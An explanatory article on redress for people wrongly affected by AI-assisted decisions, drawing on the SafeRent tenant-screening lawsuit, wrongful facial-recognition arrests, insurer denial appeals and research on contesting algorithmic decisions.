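# Redress and error correction for people harmed by AI decisions

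## What is redress for an AI decision?

Redress for an AI decision means putting right a wrongful decision that software made or helped to make. It can include reversing the decision, repaying money, compensating the person, correcting records and apologising. Lenders, landlords, employers, benefit offices and police forces use scores, matches and recommendations from software to decide who gets a loan or a flat, whose benefit stops and whom to question. Most AI regulation applies before harm occurs, through risk assessment, testing and documentation, while redress begins after a system in use has made a wrong decision about someone. Fanni, Steinkogler and colleagues (2022) argued in *Enhancing human agency through redress in Artificial Intelligence Systems* that people had few means to contest faulty AI decisions and that the law should give them a right to do so. The *Global Index on Responsible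 AI* (2026) calls redress "the point at which responsibility becomes meaningful to those affected" and still lists it among the things governments need to make central.

### A refused flat

In the spring of 2021 Mary Louis, a security guard in Massachusetts, applied for a flat in a complex run by Metropolitan Management Group. She had a low credit score and a housing voucher, a public subsidy that covered about 69% of her rent and went straight to the landlord. On 27 May Metropolitan emailed her that a "third-party service" had denied her tenancy. The service was SafeRent, which turns credit history, debts and eviction records into a score between 200 and 800. Louis scored 324 and needed 443, according to The Guardian's *She didn't get an apartment because of an AI-generated score* (2024), and the 11-page screening report did not explain how the software calculated her score.

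Louis wrote back on 6 July, offering references to show that she had paid her rent on time or early for at least 16 years. Metropolitan replied four minutes later, "we do not accept appeals", according to the National Consumer Law Center's *Amended Complaint* (2022), which sets out her lawyers' allegations. The email also invited her to apply again once she felt the screening would come out differently. This offered her recourse, which meant changing her circumstances and trying again, but she had asked for contestation, which meant challenging the decision as wrong and having it changed. She ended up in a flat that cost $200 a month more, in an area with more crime.

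An automated decision is one that software makes about a person with no meaningful human involvement. In an AI-assisted decision, a person formally decides after receiving a score, match or recommendation from an AI system. Having an employee somewhere in the process does not by itself make a decision AI-assisted. Draft guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, lists five marks of meaningful involvement (*What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, 2026). The human should review the decision while review can still affect it, be able to influence the outcome, have the authority to alter it, understand the system's logic and limits, and take the relevant data into account. Occasional spot checks do not qualify, because no human is involved in the unchecked decisions.

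British guidance does not bind a Massachusetts landlord, but by its standard Louis's refusal looks automated. An employee typed the email, but staff who say they cannot override a score have no discretion. Monica Douglas, the other named plaintiff in the lawsuit that followed, was refused by a different landlord over her score from the same product. Her first appeal failed. A local housing group then helped her write a second, and the landlord accepted her, so someone there was able to override the score.

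The European Commission's *Article 3* page gives the EU AI Act's definitions of the two companies' roles. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority. SafeRent corresponds to the provider and Metropolitan to the deployer. Metropolitan blamed the screening, although landlords choose the minimum score in consultation with SafeRent. SafeRent told the court that it was not a landlord and made no housing decisions. Kelley (2023), in *Memorandum and Order on Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*, found it plausible that SafeRent "effectively controls" the outcome, since it alone determines the scores and landlords pick their cut-offs without knowing the formula. Kelley was ruling on the allegations, before any evidence was heard. Six days earlier, after a full trial over another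 SafeRent product, a federal court in Connecticut had found that the plaintiffs failed to prove that SafeRent made housing unavailable to anyone.

SafeRent's marketing described the tool as "rules-based", with factors weighted by statistical significance, so it may be much simpler than the machine-learning systems people usually associate with AI. This made little difference to Louis, who could not see the weights.

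### Where the error comes from

How to correct a decision depends on what went wrong. The data about the person may be faulty, the model may predict badly, the rule may be unlawful, or staff may misuse a sound output.

Wrong data is the easiest of these to fix. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *AI Tenant Screening* (2026) recounts the case of Mikhail Arroyo, a young man with disabilities who could not move into his mother's building because a screening product called CrimSafe flagged a criminal record. He had no conviction; a theft charge against him had been dismissed. To fix such an error, someone has to check the entry against the court file, correct it and run the decision again. The correction also has to reach the original source, or the same error will turn up in the next application. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben,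 Meding and König, 2026) argues that a decision maker should, by its own standards, reverse a decision based on incorrect information if the correction would have changed the result. True data can also mislead. Douglas had an eviction on file because, she said, her landlord had wanted the unit for a relative. That record could not be deleted as false, so she needed a way to explain it.

A model that predicts badly is much harder for one person to expose than an error in her file. Credit scores estimate the chance that a borrower will fall 90 days behind on a loan. Louis's lawyers alleged that SafeRent relied on them to predict how people behave as tenants, and ignored vouchers that pay on average more than 73% of the rent in Massachusetts. If they were right, the model underrated voucher holders as a group, and correcting Louis's file would not have helped, because her debts were real. The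 remedy is to compare scores with what tenants later paid, over many tenancies, and then change or withdraw the model. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, point out that experts judge a model's reliability on its overall track record, and that developers and deployers are responsible for demonstrating it. A person contesting a decision about herself has to find the error on her own, and one good tenant's bad score is weak evidence that the model is unreliable.

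Even a model that predicts as well as the data allow will produce wrong decisions. Freiesleben and colleagues write such a decision as a threshold rule that accepts a person if p(x) > τ, where p(x) is the probability that a person with characteristics x will, say, pay the rent, and τ is the level the decision maker has chosen. Suppose a landlord sets τ at 0.8 and 100 people apply whose true probability is 0.7. The landlord refuses all of them, although 70 would have paid. Those 70 refusals are wrong, but an engineer can't fix them by repairing the model, because its estimate was correct given the applicants' characteristics. Only a lower threshold would help, or more evidence about each applicant, such as the references that Metropolitan would not consider.

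A decision rule can be unlawful even when it works exactly as its author intended. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission sued iTutorGroup, an online tutoring company, over hiring software that rejected more than 200 qualified applicants because of their age. An age cut-off needs no machine learning. To correct an unlawful rule, someone with authority over it, whether the deployer, a regulator, a court or a legislature, has to end it, and then somebody has to reopen the decisions already made under it. What counts as unlawful can also change. Part of Louis's claim rested on disparate impact, the doctrine that a neutral-looking practice can be illegal discrimination if it falls harder on a protected group without sufficient justification. The National Apartment Association, a landlords' trade body, reports in *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* that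 in January 2026 the US housing department proposed deleting its regulations on such claims.

When staff misuse an AI system, little or none of the error comes from the software. For example, a detective might treat a face-recognition match as proof of identity when the system supplies it only as a lead. The correction is to train staff, change the procedure and allow staff to depart from the output. Providers still bear some responsibility, because the AI Act has a category of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use outside the system's intended purpose that ordinary human behaviour makes likely.

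One refusal can have several of these faults. Louis's lawyers challenged both the prediction and the legality of the practice, and Metropolitan's four-minute reply was poor handling even if the score was sound.

An error can be a one-off or systematic, meaning that a single fault in data, model or rule produces many wrong decisions. The person refused can't tell which kind it is. Arroyo's dismissed charge could have been one clerk's slip, or the software could have reported every dismissed charge as a record. Reversing his refusal would fully correct a clerk's slip, but if the software was at fault, everyone else it affected would still be wronged. The iTutorGroup rejections also looked isolated until someone compared them. A systematic error calls for a look-back review, which re-examines past decisions that the fault may have affected, without waiting for complaints. The benefit scandals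 that reached thousands of households were systematic errors.

### Stages and avenues

Redress has six stages and can fail at any of them. Louis's case reached the last stage but skipped the part she most wanted.

| Stage | What has to happen | What happened to Louis |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The person learns of the decision and its basis | She received an email and a report with her score, but no weights |
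| Complaint | The person asks for a change | She wrote to Metropolitan with references |
| Investigation | Someone with access to the file and the system looks for the fault | Metropolitan did not investigate; her lawyers took it up in a 2022 lawsuit |
| Reversal | The decision maker changes the decision | Metropolitan never did, and she rented elsewhere |
| Compensation | Someone pays for the loss | SafeRent agreed to a class settlement, which the court approved in November 2024 |
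| Prevention | Someone removes the cause | SafeRent changed its product for voucher holders |

The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions, LLC* gives the terms of the settlement. SafeRent agreed to pay up to $2.275 million, including up to $1.175 million for class members. For at least five years it may not use its scoring model to recommend "approve" or "decline" for voucher holders unless civil rights experts validate the model, and it must train its clients in the limits of its scores. The Guardian reports that the class had more than 400 people, so the average payment would be less than $3,000 if everyone claimed. Louis's extra rent alone would have totaled roughly $8,000 by the time the settlement was approved, although she also received a $10,000 award as a named plaintiff. SafeRent admitted no fault. *Renter scoring firm agrees to pay $2.2 million to settle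 case* (Bedayn, 2024) quotes its statement that it still believes the scores comply with the law and that litigation is "time-consuming and expensive".

Compensation is unusual. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025), a study of responses to recorded AI incidents, found compensation in 65 incidents, or 6.13%. The study covers only incidents that someone noticed and wrote up, so the share among all AI harms could well be lower.

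*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) uses "recourse" to mean stopping the harm, though elsewhere the term can mean reapplying with better credentials. It uses "repair" for restoring the person's earlier position and "reparation" for compensation. For any remedy to work, the paper says, the necessary parties must agree to it or face effective compulsion, and it must be physically, technically and legally possible. Delay can make the second condition harder to meet. A landlord can reverse a refusal while the flat is empty, but once another tenant has moved in, the main remedy left is money.

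A person who wants a decision changed has five main avenues, including an internal appeal, a regulator and an ombudsman. An internal appeal is usually the first, since it is cheap and the organisation can reverse its decision the same day, but it depends on the organisation being willing to look at the decision again. A regulator can demand documents, examine a whole market and impose penalties. Regulators tend to pursue patterns rather than individual cases, and fines go to the state, although some regulators can get money to victims. The US Federal Trade Commission, for example, can sue a company and refund the people it injured. An ombudsman is an independent office that investigates individual complaints free of charge and recommends or orders remedies, but only in the sectors its mandate covers.

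Courts can compel disclosure and bind both provider and deployer, but few people who have been refused a flat or a small loan can afford to sue. Collective action spreads the cost over everyone with the same grievance, so it suits systematic errors. But it is slow. Louis waited three and a half years from refusal to approved settlement. Kevin De Liban, a lawyer who fought Arkansas over software that cut disabled people's home-care hours, told the Guardian, "You can't bring these types of cases every day".

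### How many errors complaints correct

For an organisation that relies on complaints to find its mistakes, the share of errors corrected is a product of three shares:

**share corrected = L × C × R**

L is the share of wronged people who learn the basis for the decision, C is the share of those people who then complain, and R is the share of complainants whose decision the organisation reverses. Louis learned her score and complained, but R was zero at Metropolitan, so the product was zero for her.

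Take a hypothetical agency that makes 100,000 decisions and gets 4% of them wrong.

| Step | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 4% of 100,000 | 4,000 |
| Learn of the basis | 40% | 1,600 |
| Complain | 10% | 160 |
| Win | 70% | 112 |

Complaints correct 112 of 4,000 errors, or 2.8%. The result is this small because it is the product of three shares, even though none of them is extremely low and the 70% success rate would look generous on its own.

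Improving any one of the three shares would correct more errors, if the other two stayed the same. If every wronged complainant won, the agency would correct 160 of the 4,000 errors, or 4%. If every wronged person learned of the decision's basis, it would correct 280, or 7%. If everyone who learned of it complained, it would correct 1,120, or 28%. In practice the other shares would also change, since people who complain only after a push may have weaker evidence or less help than those who complain unprompted. The formula also leaves out look-back reviews. If all 4,000 errors came from one fault, properly investigating a single complaint could lead the agency to all of them.

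R differs from the reversal rate that an organisation would normally publish, which covers everyone who challenged a decision, including people whom the agency judged correctly. Suppose 340 such people also challenge their decisions, and all of them lose. The agency then reports 112 reversals out of 500 challenges, a rate of 22.4%. An outsider cannot tell from that rate that the agency corrected seven in ten of the errors that people challenged, or that another 3,840 errors went unchallenged.

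## How do people learn they were wronged, and how many complain?

Three shares determine how many errors complaints correct, and two of them apply before anyone reviews a decision. These are the share of people who learn the basis for the decision and the share of those who then complain. The first step can fail badly in police facial recognition, where many of the people arrested never learn that software picked them out. Health insurance provides more evidence on the second step, because US insurers have to report how many of their denials patients appeal.

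### From a match to an arrest

A detective starts with a still of the suspect, usually from a security camera. Facial recognition software compares the face with a database of mugshots, driving-licence photos or pictures scraped from the web, and returns a list of people who look similar. If the culprit is not in the database, the software can still return a list, and every name on it will be wrong. An examiner or detective then picks one candidate, so the arrest that follows is an AI-assisted decision.

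After someone stole watches from a Detroit shop in 2018, Michigan's system returned hundreds of photos, and a trained state examiner chose Robert Williams's. Detroit police put his picture in a lineup of six and showed it to a shop employee who had not been there during the theft and had only seen the video. The employee picked Williams, and police arrested him in January 2020.

The lineup adds little to the evidence from the software's match. The software has already searched a large database for someone who resembles the culprit, and the witness then sees that person among fillers who look less like the culprit. Gary Wells, a psychologist who studies eyewitness errors, told the Washington Post that of course witnesses would pick the lookalike. *More than a dozen wrongful arrests* (Yu and Wessler) attributes at least seven wrongful arrests to lineups tainted in this way.

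Police did not use a lineup to identify Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma. Someone had impersonated account holders at banks in three Maryland counties, and a bank investigator emailed a picture of the suspect to a list of police and private investigators. A person on the list ran it through facial recognition and sent back Williams's name. The investigator told police in one county that the name came from facial recognition, but not who had run the search or how. Police in the other two counties heard only that the suspect had been "recognized". Detectives compared the photos by eye, thought Williams and the suspect looked alike, and got warrants. Williams, who had never been to Maryland, spent six months in jail.

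The highest count comes from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group that represents several of the people arrested. Its *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (June 2026) lists 15 known cases in the United States. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* lists at least nine as of March 2026. Totals depend partly on which cases are included. The Washington Post includes Jason Vernau, whom the software correctly identified as the man in a bank's video. He was cashing a legitimate cheque, and the bank had sent police the wrong clip. The ACLU's April list of names omits him.

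That list also omits Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested for cheque fraud in 2024. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed he had not been at the bank. In November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss his suit against the detective, holding that the constitution forbids an arrest based on an uncorroborated AI conclusion, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The judge has not yet decided whether the detective did what Osorio alleges.

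All these counts are minimums, because a case is listed only if somebody finds out about the match, the charges fail, and a lawyer or reporter makes it public. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) gives some idea of how many cases the counts could miss. Its reporters found 23 police departments with records detailed enough to show what officers did after a match, and 15 of them had arrested people without any independent evidence tying them to the crime. Florence, one of the 15, made four such arrests. One of the four people pleaded guilty, so an arrest without corroboration is not necessarily wrongful, but nobody has checked the rest of these arrests the way a defence lawyer would.

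### What the police told them

The Washington Post obtained records of more than 1,000 investigations in which police used facial recognition, and compared them with court files. According to its article *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* (2024), officers routinely left the software out of their public reports. They wrote that they had identified a suspect "through investigative means", or credited a witness or another officer. In Coral Springs, Florida, the department attached a message to each search result telling detectives not to document the lead.

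The best numbers come from Miami, where police ran 2,500 searches over four years in investigations that led to at least 186 arrests and more than 50 convictions. Only 1 in 16 of the people arrested learned that police had used the software. Reporters couldn't reach everyone, so the true share may be somewhat higher. In some cases, police had used the software for another purpose, such as finding a known suspect's social media account. Still, if wrongly arrested people were no better informed than the others, L was about 6%. Even if everyone who learned of the software's use had complained and won, about 94% of the errors would have stood. The county's chief public defender did not know which of his own clients the software had identified until the Post showed him a list.

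Most people whose wrongful arrests became known found out by luck that facial recognition had identified them. Some heard it during interrogation, when an officer mentioned that "the computer" had found them. Quran Reid, who lived in Atlanta, spent six days in jail over purses bought with stolen credit cards in Louisiana, a state he said he had never visited. The detective's sworn statement cited "a credible source". Days into his detention, Reid learned from his lawyer that the source was software. The lawyer then pointed out that Reid has a mole on his face and the man in the picture does not, and the case ended. The sheriff's office later agreed to pay Reid $200,000, according to the AI Incident Database's *Police Use of Facial Recognition Software Causes Wrongful Arrests Without Defendant Knowledge*.

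Christopher Gatlin's public defender had never heard of police using facial recognition until she saw it mentioned in a police report, so she taught herself how it worked. Months after the arrest, an officer mentioned in a deposition that he had filmed the photo lineup. The video showed detectives steering the victim, who had a brain injury and had first pointed to another man, towards Gatlin's picture. A judge threw out the identification, and prosecutors dropped the charges in March 2024, more than two years after the arrest. Gatlin had spent 16 months in jail, partly because he cut off an ankle monitor while on release.

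Several police departments told the Post that they need not disclose a match because it is only a lead and they never arrest on it alone. That would be a fair argument if the later evidence were independent of the match, but when the evidence is a lineup built around the match, the defendant needs to know about the match to see what is wrong with the lineup.

The law only partly helps. US prosecutors must hand over evidence that favours the defendant, but courts disagree on whether a facial recognition result counts as such evidence. The EU AI Act requires telling people about some uses of high-risk systems. The United States has no federal law on facial recognition, and the Post found only seven states that explicitly required disclosure. In Arvada, Colorado, police documents show that officers have disclosed every use since a state law required it in 2022. That is one department's own record,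 but the contrast with Miami is large.

Defendants who know about the match may still not get the information they need to challenge it. Francisco Arteaga, charged with an armed robbery in New Jersey, asked for the software's error rate and the full list of candidates. In 2023 an appeals court ruled that he had a right to such information. The New York police, who had run the search, declined to provide it, and prosecutors reduced the charges. By then Arteaga had waited four years in jail. He pleaded guilty to a lesser robbery charge because, he said, he wanted to get back to his children. He maintains his innocence. A guilty plea keeps a case like his off any list of known errors, even if the defendant is innocent.

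Sometimes the police discover the mistake. In Reno, Nevada, a detective concluded that a colleague had wrongly jailed Jason Killinger, whom a casino's facial recognition had flagged. She testified that she had been ordered not to write a report, according to court records described in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harm from AI. In Miami, the prosecutor's office promised better disclosure after seeing the Post's findings but would not commit to reviewing the 186 arrests. A senior prosecutor thought it more important to work on future policy. That may be a defensible use of staff time, but it means that anyone in the group who was wrongly convicted has to find the error on their own.

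### The Detroit settlement

Williams sued Detroit in 2021 and settled in June 2024. The city agreed to pay him $300,000 (White, 2024, *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*) and admitted no liability. The terms are in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (2024), and the court can enforce them for four years.

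Detroit already had a 2019 rule that a match could not be the sole basis for an arrest. Police still arrested Williams and, in 2023, Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant. In both cases a lineup followed the match, so officers could say they had more than the match. The settlement closes this gap by barring police from holding a lineup based on a match unless they have independent, reliable evidence against the person. A match plus a lineup pick is no longer enough for a warrant. In a lineup, police may not use the photo the software found or tell the witness about the match, and they must show the pictures one at a time. Two supervisors must approve a warrant request.

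The settlement also requires examiners to record on a form the quality of the suspect's image, any edits to it, and how many other photos of the matched person the database holds. If there are five and the software returned only one, the match looks weaker. When prosecutors charge someone in a case where police used facial recognition, the police must give them these forms. The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement* (2024) explains that defence lawyers may then obtain the forms, though the settlement does not require police to tell the defendant directly.

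The settlement also required the department's civil rights division to audit, within 180 days, every arrest and warrant that followed a facial recognition lead. The audit was to use a log of requests that began in February 2017 and cover arrests up to August 2023. For each case the auditors had to look for independent evidence, and where they found none, the department had to notify the prosecutor. This can reach people who never suspected that software was involved, but only if prosecutors tell them. In 2026 the department told BridgeDetroit, a local news site, that it had finished the audit, but it could not immediately supply a summary of the findings, without which outsiders cannot tell whether the audit cleared anyone.

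Detroit police ran 136 facial recognition searches in 2021 and 100 in 2023, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*, then 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025. The department credits the new rules, which it put into practice in August 2024, but they can't be the whole explanation. Even if all 28 of the 2024 searches took place before August, police were running at most four a month by then, down from about eight a month in 2023. Woodruff's lawsuit and the approaching settlement probably made officers more careful. The department has no figures on how many searches led to arrests, so the decline does not directly show that fewer innocent people went to jail, although nine searches are unlikely to have produced many wrongful arrests.

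### Appeals against insurers

A patient whose insurer refuses to pay normally gets a letter that gives a reason and explains how to appeal. This is far better notice than in a Miami arrest, but few people complain.

KFF, a health policy research group, publishes counts from insurers' reports to the government. According to its *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 50 Million Prior Authorization Determinations* (2025), private plans for older and disabled Americans fully or partly refused 3.2 million requests for advance approval of care in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of these refusals, and insurers at least partly overturned 81.7% of those appealed. Patients with plans from HealthCare.gov, the federal marketplace where people buy their own insurance, appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims that year, and insurers reversed 44% of the denials they appealed. Both sets of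 figures cover all denials, whether or not software played a part in them.

It is tempting to read the 81.7% as an error rate. To see why it isn't one, take 1,000 Medicare Advantage refusals. Patients appeal 117 of them, and the insurers overturn about 96 and uphold about 21. Nobody has tested the other 883. If all of those were correct, 96 refusals in 1,000 were wrong. If all of them were wrong, the figure is 979. In general, where a is the share of denials appealed and r is the share of appeals that succeed:

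**a × r ≤ share of denials that were wrong ≤ 1 − a × (1 − r)**

The two limits always differ by 1 − a, the share of decisions that nobody appealed, so a change in the success rate moves the range without narrowing it.

| Denials | Appealed | Overturned | Lowest possible share wrong | Highest possible share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, 2023 | 11.7% | 81.7% | 9.6% | 97.9% |
| HealthCare.gov, 2023, taking appeals as 1% | 1% | 44% | 0.44% | 99.44% |
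| nH Predict, as plaintiffs allege | 0.2% | 90% | 0.18% | 99.98% |

Even these limits hold only if appeals reach the right answer. An insurer may uphold a bad refusal, or reverse a reasonable one because the doctor has since sent a document that was missing from the original file.

The last row of the table comes from a lawsuit over nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing home or similar facility after leaving hospital. naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, used it for Medicare Advantage patients. In November 2023 the families of two patients who had died sued in Minnesota. They alleged that UnitedHealth let the tool's estimates override doctors' judgement, that the tool had a 90% error rate, and that the company kept using it because only about 0.2% of patients would appeal. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions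 and describes it as a guide to the care a patient may need.

The 90% is the share of appealed denials that insurers or judges later reversed, and by the plaintiffs' own account almost nobody appealed. If both of their numbers are right, the tool could still have been wrong in almost every case or almost none. A high reversal rate on appeal is nonetheless a good reason for a company to investigate the denials nobody appealed. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed several of the claims, ruling that federal Medicare law displaces them, but let the claims for breach of contract and breach of good faith go ahead. He did not decide whether nH Predict was inaccurate or whether it had replaced doctors' judgement.

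A random sample avoids this problem because cases are chosen regardless of who complained. The US health department's inspector general used one in *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), which examined 250 refusals that 15 large insurers issued in one week of June 2019. It found that 13% of such refusals were wrong because the requests met Medicare's coverage rules. KFF's figures cover a different year, so the comparison is inexact. But 13% is far below the success rate on appeal, which suggests that people mostly appeal refusals they have good reason to think are wrong. If the same rate applied to the 3.2 million refusals in 2023, insurers would have wrongly refused about 416,000 requests, more than the total number patients appealed.

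### Why people do not complain

Felstiner, Abel and Sarat gave the standard account in *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (1980). A person must first see that she has been injured (naming), then hold someone responsible (blaming), and then ask them for a remedy (claiming). Most grievances drop out along the way. Non-disclosure by police disrupts blaming in particular. Reid knew he was in jail for something he had not done, but he could not blame the search because he did not know about it.

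The share of people who make a claim depends heavily on the kind of wrong. Miller and Sarat, in *Grievances, Claims, and Disputes* (1980), analysed a survey of American households and found that about 70% of those with a serious grievance raised it with the other party. For discrimination, the figure was about 29%. The survey was done well before automated screening, but the finding is worrying for AI decisions because so many of the known complaints about them concern discrimination. Bumiller, for *The Civil Rights Society* (1988), interviewed people who believed they had suffered discrimination but had not pursued it. Many feared that if they complained they would lose what they still had, such as a job, and doubted that the law would be on their side.

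Cost and fatigue can also deter people from complaining. Herd and Moynihan's *Administrative Burden* (2018) distinguishes between the effort of finding out about a procedure, the effort of completing it, and the stress and stigma involved. These burdens are heaviest for people who are ill, poor or short of time, who often have the most to lose from a wrong decision. A patient whose insurer stops paying for a nursing home has to appeal while recovering from a stroke or a broken hip, and the bills start before the appeal is decided.

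People who were wrongfully arrested faced the same pressures in their most severe form. Robert Dillon, a Florida crab fisherman, had to borrow money and pledge the title to his truck to get out of jail. Gatlin could not raise the $75,000 he needed. Most of the eight people the Washington Post interviewed said they had come to fear the police, to whom they would have to complain. Alonzo Sawyer, whom Maryland police wrongly arrested over an assault on a bus driver, asked, "how do I beat a machine?" He got out after his wife drove 90 miles to confront the probation officer who had wrongly confirmed his identity. Someone without such a relative, or a lawyer with time to spare, would have had a much harder time.

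There is less evidence on what raises the complaint rate than on why it is low. Disclosure laws can raise the share of people who learn the basis for a decision, as in Arvada, but the Post did not measure whether defendants there then challenged more matches. A letter alone seems to do little, since patients in the HealthCare.gov data who receive one still appeal fewer than one denial in a hundred. Practical help looks more promising, as in Monica Douglas's successful second appeal over her SafeRent score, though one case cannot show how often help would work.

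The surest way to get more decisions reviewed is to stop requiring people to complain. Medicare Advantage does this at the second stage of appeal. An insurer that rejects a patient's appeal must send the case to an independent reviewer, whether or not the patient asks, so patients don't miss this review because they are exhausted or afraid. But the patient still has to make the first appeal, and nearly nine in ten refusals are never appealed.

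## What does it take to show that a decision was wrong?

A person who complains has to give the organisation a reason to change its decision, and the information she needs depends on whether she wants recourse or contestation. A refused borrower who seeks recourse, by paying off a debt and applying again, needs to know how the lender's model responds to different applicants. A borrower who contests the refusal, because she would have repaid the loan, needs evidence that the lender got her own case wrong, which is harder to get. Freiesleben and colleagues point out that researchers have worked far more on recourse than on contestation, and that decision makers have little incentive to provide evidence against themselves.

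### Accurate explanations that miss the error

The best-known tool for recourse is the counterfactual explanation, which names a small change that would have produced the opposite decision: "we would have accepted you if your income were £35,000". Suppose a lender computes

**score = income in thousands of pounds − 5 × missed payments on file**

and accepts anyone who scores at least 30. An applicant earns £32,000 and her file shows one missed payment, so she scores 27 and the lender refuses her. With £35,000 she would have scored 30, so the explanation is accurate. But the missed payment belongs to someone else with the same name. Her correct score is 32, and the lender should have accepted her. Nothing in the explanation hints at this, and she may spend a year trying to earn another £3,000.

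If a lender rejects an applicant whose file wrongly lists missed payments, the explanation "We would have accepted you if you had no missed payments" would alert her to the error at once. But the lender chooses which explanation to send, and a different one could be equally accurate. A counterfactual explanation exposes a wrong entry only if it mentions that entry, whereas a copy of the file would show her every entry.

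Some counterfactuals suggest that a model made an error without showing which decision was wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree, a model that sorts applicants through a series of yes-or-no questions, on a standard set of 1,000 German credit records. The tree refused one applicant who asked to borrow 1,344 but would have accepted the same person asking for 1,382. Wanting a bigger loan shouldn't make anyone a safer borrower, so one of the two decisions is probably wrong, but it could be the acceptance rather than the refusal. The example is somewhat extreme because the researchers let the tree grow without limit, and it learned quirks of its training data. It classified 68% of test applicants correctly, while accepting everyone would have scored about 70%.

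An invented case in the same paper shows that the refusal can be right. Suppose a lender wants to accept applicants whose true chance of repaying is above 50%, but the model doubles the true chance for anyone below 50%. An applicant with a 20% chance gets an estimate of 40%, and the lender refuses him. If his chance were 26%, the estimate would be 52% and the lender would accept him. This counterfactual exposes a bad model, since nobody with a 26% chance of repaying should get the loan. It doesn't help the applicant, because his 20% chance is still well below what the lender requires. The paper proves similar results for two other popular methods: LIME, which approximates the model near one person with a simple linear formula, and Anchors, which finds conditions that keep a decision the same.

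### When a decision counts as wrong

The lender wants to accept people whose probability of repaying, p(x), is above its threshold τ. It does not know that probability, and it may not have the applicant's true characteristics, x. What it has is a model's estimate, p̂, and the characteristics in its file, x̃. So there are two rules to compare:

- The lender accepts if **p̂(x̃) > τ**.
- It should accept, given her true characteristics, if **p(x) > τ**.

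Freiesleben and colleagues call a decision epistemically contestable when these rules give different answers because the model or the file is wrong. They call it normatively contestable when it does not match whether she would actually repay, which is what the lender cares about. In the earlier example, 100 rental applicants each had a 70% chance of paying and were refused because the threshold was 80%. Seventy of those refusals are normatively contestable, and none is epistemically contestable. Both definitions use the decision maker's own aims as the standard, so a lender shown to be wrong cannot reply that it has different values.

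Nobody can check either definition directly. The true probability is unknown, and if a lender refuses an applicant, no one finds out whether she would have repaid. She needs indirect evidence, and the paper proposes three kinds.

The strongest ground for a challenge is a false entry in the file. The applicant has to prove the true value and show that the model would accept her with it. The paper therefore recommends "what-if" access, which would let her run the model on a limited set of other inputs. In the example above, she would enter zero missed payments and get a score of 32. The lender could object that its model is too unreliable for the new score to count, but that would also undermine its refusal, which relied on the same model.

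A person contesting a decision can also bring evidence that the model never considered. A student flagged for cheating by software can show her drafts and the document's version history, and Mary Louis offered to document 16 years of rent payments. The paper proves that extra information never increases the expected number of wrong decisions if the decision maker uses it optimally, which is a large assumption. A landlord has no model of how much a reference should count, so the applicant has to persuade a person, and the landlord has to employ someone with the authority to change the decision.

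The remaining kind is disagreement among equally good models, which the paper calls predictive multiplicity. Developers make arbitrary choices when they train a model, such as the random numbers that start the process, and different choices can produce models that are about equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals. Suppose a lender trains 100 such models on the same data, and 60 refuse the applicant while 40 accept her. Whichever answer is right, at least 40 of the models are wrong about her. If the lender's own model is a random draw from this group, then

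**chance of a wrong decision ≥ the smaller of (share accepting, share refusing)**

which here is 40%. The paper treats this as a ground that can warrant reversal, but that seems too strong. The smaller share can never be more than half, so the guaranteed minimum can't show that a refusal is more likely wrong than right. It is still a very good reason for a person to look at the case again. Agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because 100 models trained on the same bad data can all make the same mistake.

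The proposal has other limits, most of which the paper acknowledges. Training many models costs money, and what-if access could reveal trade secrets. The definitions don't cover discrimination, since a lender can meet its own standard while using a characteristic that the law forbids it to consider. They also work best when both sides want the same thing. A lender wants to find people who will repay, but an insurer may save money by wrongly refusing a claim, and the paper leaves open who should then supply the evidence and mediate. The paper argues that EU data protection law may already entitle people to all this evidence, citing among other things a 2025 ruling on explanations by the EU's top court, but this is the paper's own interpretation of the law.

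### Reconstructing the decision

An investigator with access to the organisation's records can do much more than the applicant. To reconstruct a decision, the investigator needs six things.

| Record | What the investigator can check |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Whether each entry matches its source, such as a court file or payslip |
| Model version | Whether the same inputs produce the same score again |
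| Threshold | Whether the score fell short of the cut-off, and by how much |
| Log | What the system returned, when, and whether any step failed |
| Staff member's action | Whether anyone considered other evidence or could have departed from the output |
| Comparable cases | Whether similar people got different decisions, and whether the same fault affected others |

Showing that a decision was wrong takes records from the time it was made. If a lender has corrected an applicant's file and retrained its model since rejecting a loan, rerunning the application today may produce an acceptance without showing what went wrong the first time. An organisation can also deliberately avoid creating records. Police in Coral Springs told detectives not to document facial recognition leads, so anyone who later investigated an arrest had no record of the lead that began it.

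Comparable cases are the hardest evidence for an individual to get, because they are in other people's files. Investigators use them to tell a one-off error from a systematic one. If the software matches payments to people by name alone, an investigator should find more borrowers with common names whose records show other people's debts.

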